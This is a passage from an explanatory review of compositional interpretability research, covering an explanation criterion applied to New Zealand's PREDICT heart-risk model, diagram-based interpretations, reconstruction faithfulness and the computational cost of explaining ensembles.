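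They are less strict with decision trees, for which they accept the composition annotation that exactly one path applies to each case. This is also true of a tree with 10,000 paths, where it helps people follow a single decision but doesn't give them an overview of the tree.

Merry and colleagues also argue that most dense neural networks, in which every node connects to every node in the next layer, are not inherently explainable. Even a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 nodes and one output has 336 connections, so there are about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to consider as parts. This number is weak evidence, because a sparse network with 336 connections has just as many sets, and researchers who trace circuits in language models don't try them one by one. The criterion is also not a necessary condition, so a network could have an explanation even if nobody finds suitable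 parts.

### The PREDICT heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, a model that estimates a patient's five-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or related illness. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients, with separate weights for women and men. It has 12 inputs and three interactions.

The explanation has 12 leaf annotations, one for each input. Four composition annotations group these into demographic factors, blood pressure and cholesterol, smoking and other diseases, and medication. A final annotation combines the groups with the formula

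risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

Here η is the sum of all the contributions, and S is the chance that a person with average measurements and no other risk factors will stay free of these illnesses for five years. For women, S is 0.9832.

The final annotation states that the groups "combine additively on the log-hazard scale", which is correct but easy to misread. With the published weights, a woman with average measurements has a risk of 1.7%. Smoking alone would raise it to 3.1%, and diabetes alone to 2.9%. Adding the two increases would give a risk of 4.3% for a woman with both, but the model gives 5.3%, because adding contributions to η multiplies the hazard, the rate at which people fall ill. Merry and colleagues wrote the explanation for academics who know predictive models, and a patient would need a different one.

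Several of the annotations contain mistakes:

- One claims that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence beside it gives 9% for women and 8% for men.
- Another claims that diabetes multiplies a woman's hazard by about 2.0 at age 40 and 1.4 at age 70. The weights printed with it give about 2.5 and 1.3.
- The annotation for demographic factors claims that all their weights are statistically significant. The leaf annotation for family history reports that its weight is not significant for women.

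In PREDICT, higher blood pressure raises risk less for patients who take blood pressure medication. Merry and colleagues include this interaction in their formulas for both blood pressure and medication. Their final annotation adds the two formulas, so it counts the interaction twice. For a woman on medication whose blood pressure is 40 points above average, the sum of the published parts gives a hazard 16% lower than PREDICT's own formula does. The interaction could reasonably go in either formula, so each is defensible when read alone, and the error appears only when someone adds them.

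These mistakes don't refute the claim that PREDICT is inherently explainable, because the criterion only requires that a correct explanation exist, and the mistakes are all easy to fix. They are also easy to find with a calculator, since each hypothesis appears beside its evidence. But Merry and colleagues give the explanation full marks for both kinds of coverage despite these mistakes, which shows that coverage measures only whether an annotation exists, even if it is wrong.

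They drafted the explanation with an AI tool in about 17 minutes and spent about two hours refining it. They report that they then checked every claim by hand, but the paper has a blank where the hours for that check should be. They did not test whether anyone could use the explanation to estimate a patient's risk, and they acknowledge that the criterion doesn't measure how useful an explanation is.

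### Diagrams with a meaning for each part

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, start from a similar picture of a model. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they connect, but the main idea can be understood from a diagram in which wires stand for quantities and boxes for calculations. One of their example models predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, which together determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is.

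The diagram shows only how the boxes connect. To get a working model, someone must also choose a function for each box. An *interpretation* gives both the diagram and the functions names that people can understand, and the names have to agree. If a box is labelled "average rainfall", a person who looked at its function should also describe it as average rainfall. The interpretation can also name individual values, so that 1 means "on" on the sprinkler wire but may mean something else on another wire.

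Tull and colleagues require this agreement for each wire and box. An interpretation is complete when every wire and box has a name, even if nobody has said what they do together. Suppose the model predicts 1 mm of rain and 5 mm from the sprinkler in summer, and 4 mm of rain and no sprinkler in winter. Someone who looked only at the rainfall box would expect the ground to be wetter, and so more slippery, in winter, but it is wetter in summer. A reader can work this out with four boxes, but in a large model the names alone may not be enough.

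Tull and colleagues describe a stronger kind of interpretation in which the human terms combine in the same way as the boxes. They find it appealing but don't require it, because the terms people use for most models don't form such an orderly system.

A reader can check some conclusions about the whole model without naming or understanding any of its parts. For example, if no route in the diagram leads from an input to an output, the input can't affect that output, whatever the boxes compute.

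*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) describes a model whose parts make sense individually but not in combination. The model reads short stories about people who move between places and pick things up, then answers questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" It has a component for each word and connects the components according to the story's grammar.

Duneau first examined the components for single words in a version of the model designed for quantum computers. Most were sensible, in that words with the same meaning had similar components. Duneau then joined the components into fragments, such as one person moving to one place, and compared how these related to the question. The model responded to whether someone had moved and where, but was poor at distinguishing who had moved. Duneau concludes that it had learned to answer something closer to "Is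 somebody in the park?"

This explained many of the model's mistakes. When another person was in the place, the model tended to answer wrongly, usually with "yes". Longer stories tend to have more sentences about the person and place in the question, which can explain the model's lower accuracy on them. These results come from a single small model on an artificial task, and the revised question only approximately separates its right answers from its wrong ones. But the fragments revealed a fault that the single words had not. A composition annotation needs this kind of evidence, and Duneau could collect it without testing every possible story.

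### Rebuilding each part from its explanation

Gauderis and colleagues build on the definition by Tull and colleagues and also require an explanation derived from a model's structure to agree with one derived from its behaviour. They point out that a trivial explanation can still pass, since describing every component as "a mathematical function" would always be correct.

They therefore add a condition called *compositional faithfulness*. From the explanation of each component, it must be possible to reconstruct what that component does:

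d(component, reconstruction) ≤ ε

Here d measures the difference between two functions, and ε is the largest difference the user will tolerate. The description "doubles its input" meets the condition for a component that does exactly that, because it specifies the output exactly. "Gives a larger output for a larger input" may be true of the same component, but it also fits many others.

Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing the components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if every reconstruction is exact, since replacing each component with an identical copy changes nothing. If ε is greater than zero, small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next, and the paper gives no limit on how much.

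A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has ten steps in sequence. The reconstruction of each step adds an error of up to 0.01 and doubles any error it receives. After two steps, the error is at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. After ten, it is at most

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 0.01 × 1,023 = 10.23

The result depends heavily on what each step does to the errors it receives:

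| Steps | Each step halves them | Each step passes them on unchanged | Each step doubles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 10.23 |

These are upper limits, and errors often partly cancel out. But the error can reach the limit of 10.23. If each step doubles its input and each reconstruction gives double the input plus 0.01, an input of 0 produces 0 in the model and 10.23 in the reconstruction. For an input of 1,000, the model's output is 1,024,000, and the same error hardly matters. To keep the total error below 0.01 in the doubling case, each part would have to be accurate to about 0.00001.

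The choice of test inputs creates another difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues allow d to cover only inputs that occur naturally. But when the reconstructions feed into one another, the later ones receive slightly wrong inputs that they may not have been tested on. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the responses of the original model and the version with substituted features also diverged in later layers.

Researchers can instead check only that the complete reconstruction behaves like the model, but they may then learn little about the model's parts. Suppose one component adds 5 to a number and the next subtracts 5. "The number stays the same" accurately describes what the pair does, but not what either component does. Gauderis and colleagues describe the same trade-off in research on language models. Methods that match each component separately can't represent patterns that span several components, while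 methods that match only the whole may produce units that don't correspond to any component of the original model.

They also propose a way to count the complexity of the connections alongside that of the parts. Their example is a model that takes 64 numbers describing an animal and identifies its species and colour. They charge 8 bits for each fitted number and 16 bits for each box or wire:

| How the model is divided | Connections | Parts | Total |
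|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Three boxes, with species and colour entangled | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| Three boxes, with species and colour separate | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

Dividing the model makes the parts simpler but triples the complexity of the connections, which a score for the parts alone would omit. Gauderis and colleagues warn that with too many connections, a reader could no longer work out how the parts interact. The totals also leave out how hard each part is for a person to understand, which they treat separately as more subjective. They concede that standard measures of this kind assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which describes people poorly.

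### Combining simple models into an ensemble

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models, for example by majority vote. People often call a single decision tree interpretable and an ensemble of trees a black box. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines this difference in terms of how much computation it takes to generate explanations. A problem is *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows only moderately with its size. The results assume that P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproven view that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

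The paper's main result is that explaining an ensemble can be intractable even if every model in it has a small, fixed size. Ensembles of a few decision trees are tractable to explain, but ensembles of linear models remain intractable even when the number of models is fixed.

In an invented example of how linear models can cause trouble, a lender asks applicants six yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds that question's weight (3, 34, 4, 12, 5 or 2) to a total. Three linear models then vote, and two yes votes are enough for a loan. The first votes yes if the total is at least 9, the second votes yes if it is at most 9, and the third always votes no. An applicant gets the loan only if the total is exactly 9.

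Suppose a rejected applicant asks which answers would have led to a loan. Answering "yes" to everything works for the first model alone, and answering "no" to everything works for the second alone. For the ensemble, the task is to find weights that add up to exactly 9, such as 4 and 5. This is easy with six questions, but if P ≠ NP, no method can quickly solve every such problem with many questions and very large weights.

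The difficulty of the applicant's question depends on how the lender combines the models. If the lender adds up the totals from several linear models instead of counting their votes, the result is another linear model whose weights are the sums of the original ones, so the question is easy again.

For an ensemble of decision trees, a computer can check every combination of one final outcome from each tree. Three trees with 100 outcomes each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but fifty trees with four outcomes each have about 10³⁰. Anyone could read one of these four-outcome trees at a glance, so every part of the ensemble would pass a part-level test. The number of combinations alone does not rule out a faster method, but the paper's result implies that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

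Computational difficulty differs from difficulty for people. An intractability result concerns the hardest cases as models grow, so a particular ensemble may still be easy to explain. The result also applies to particular kinds of explanation, which a given reader may not need. A task that is trivial for a computer can also be too hard for a person. For example, BagNet only adds up evidence from image regions, but participants in HIVE could not do this reliably by eye.
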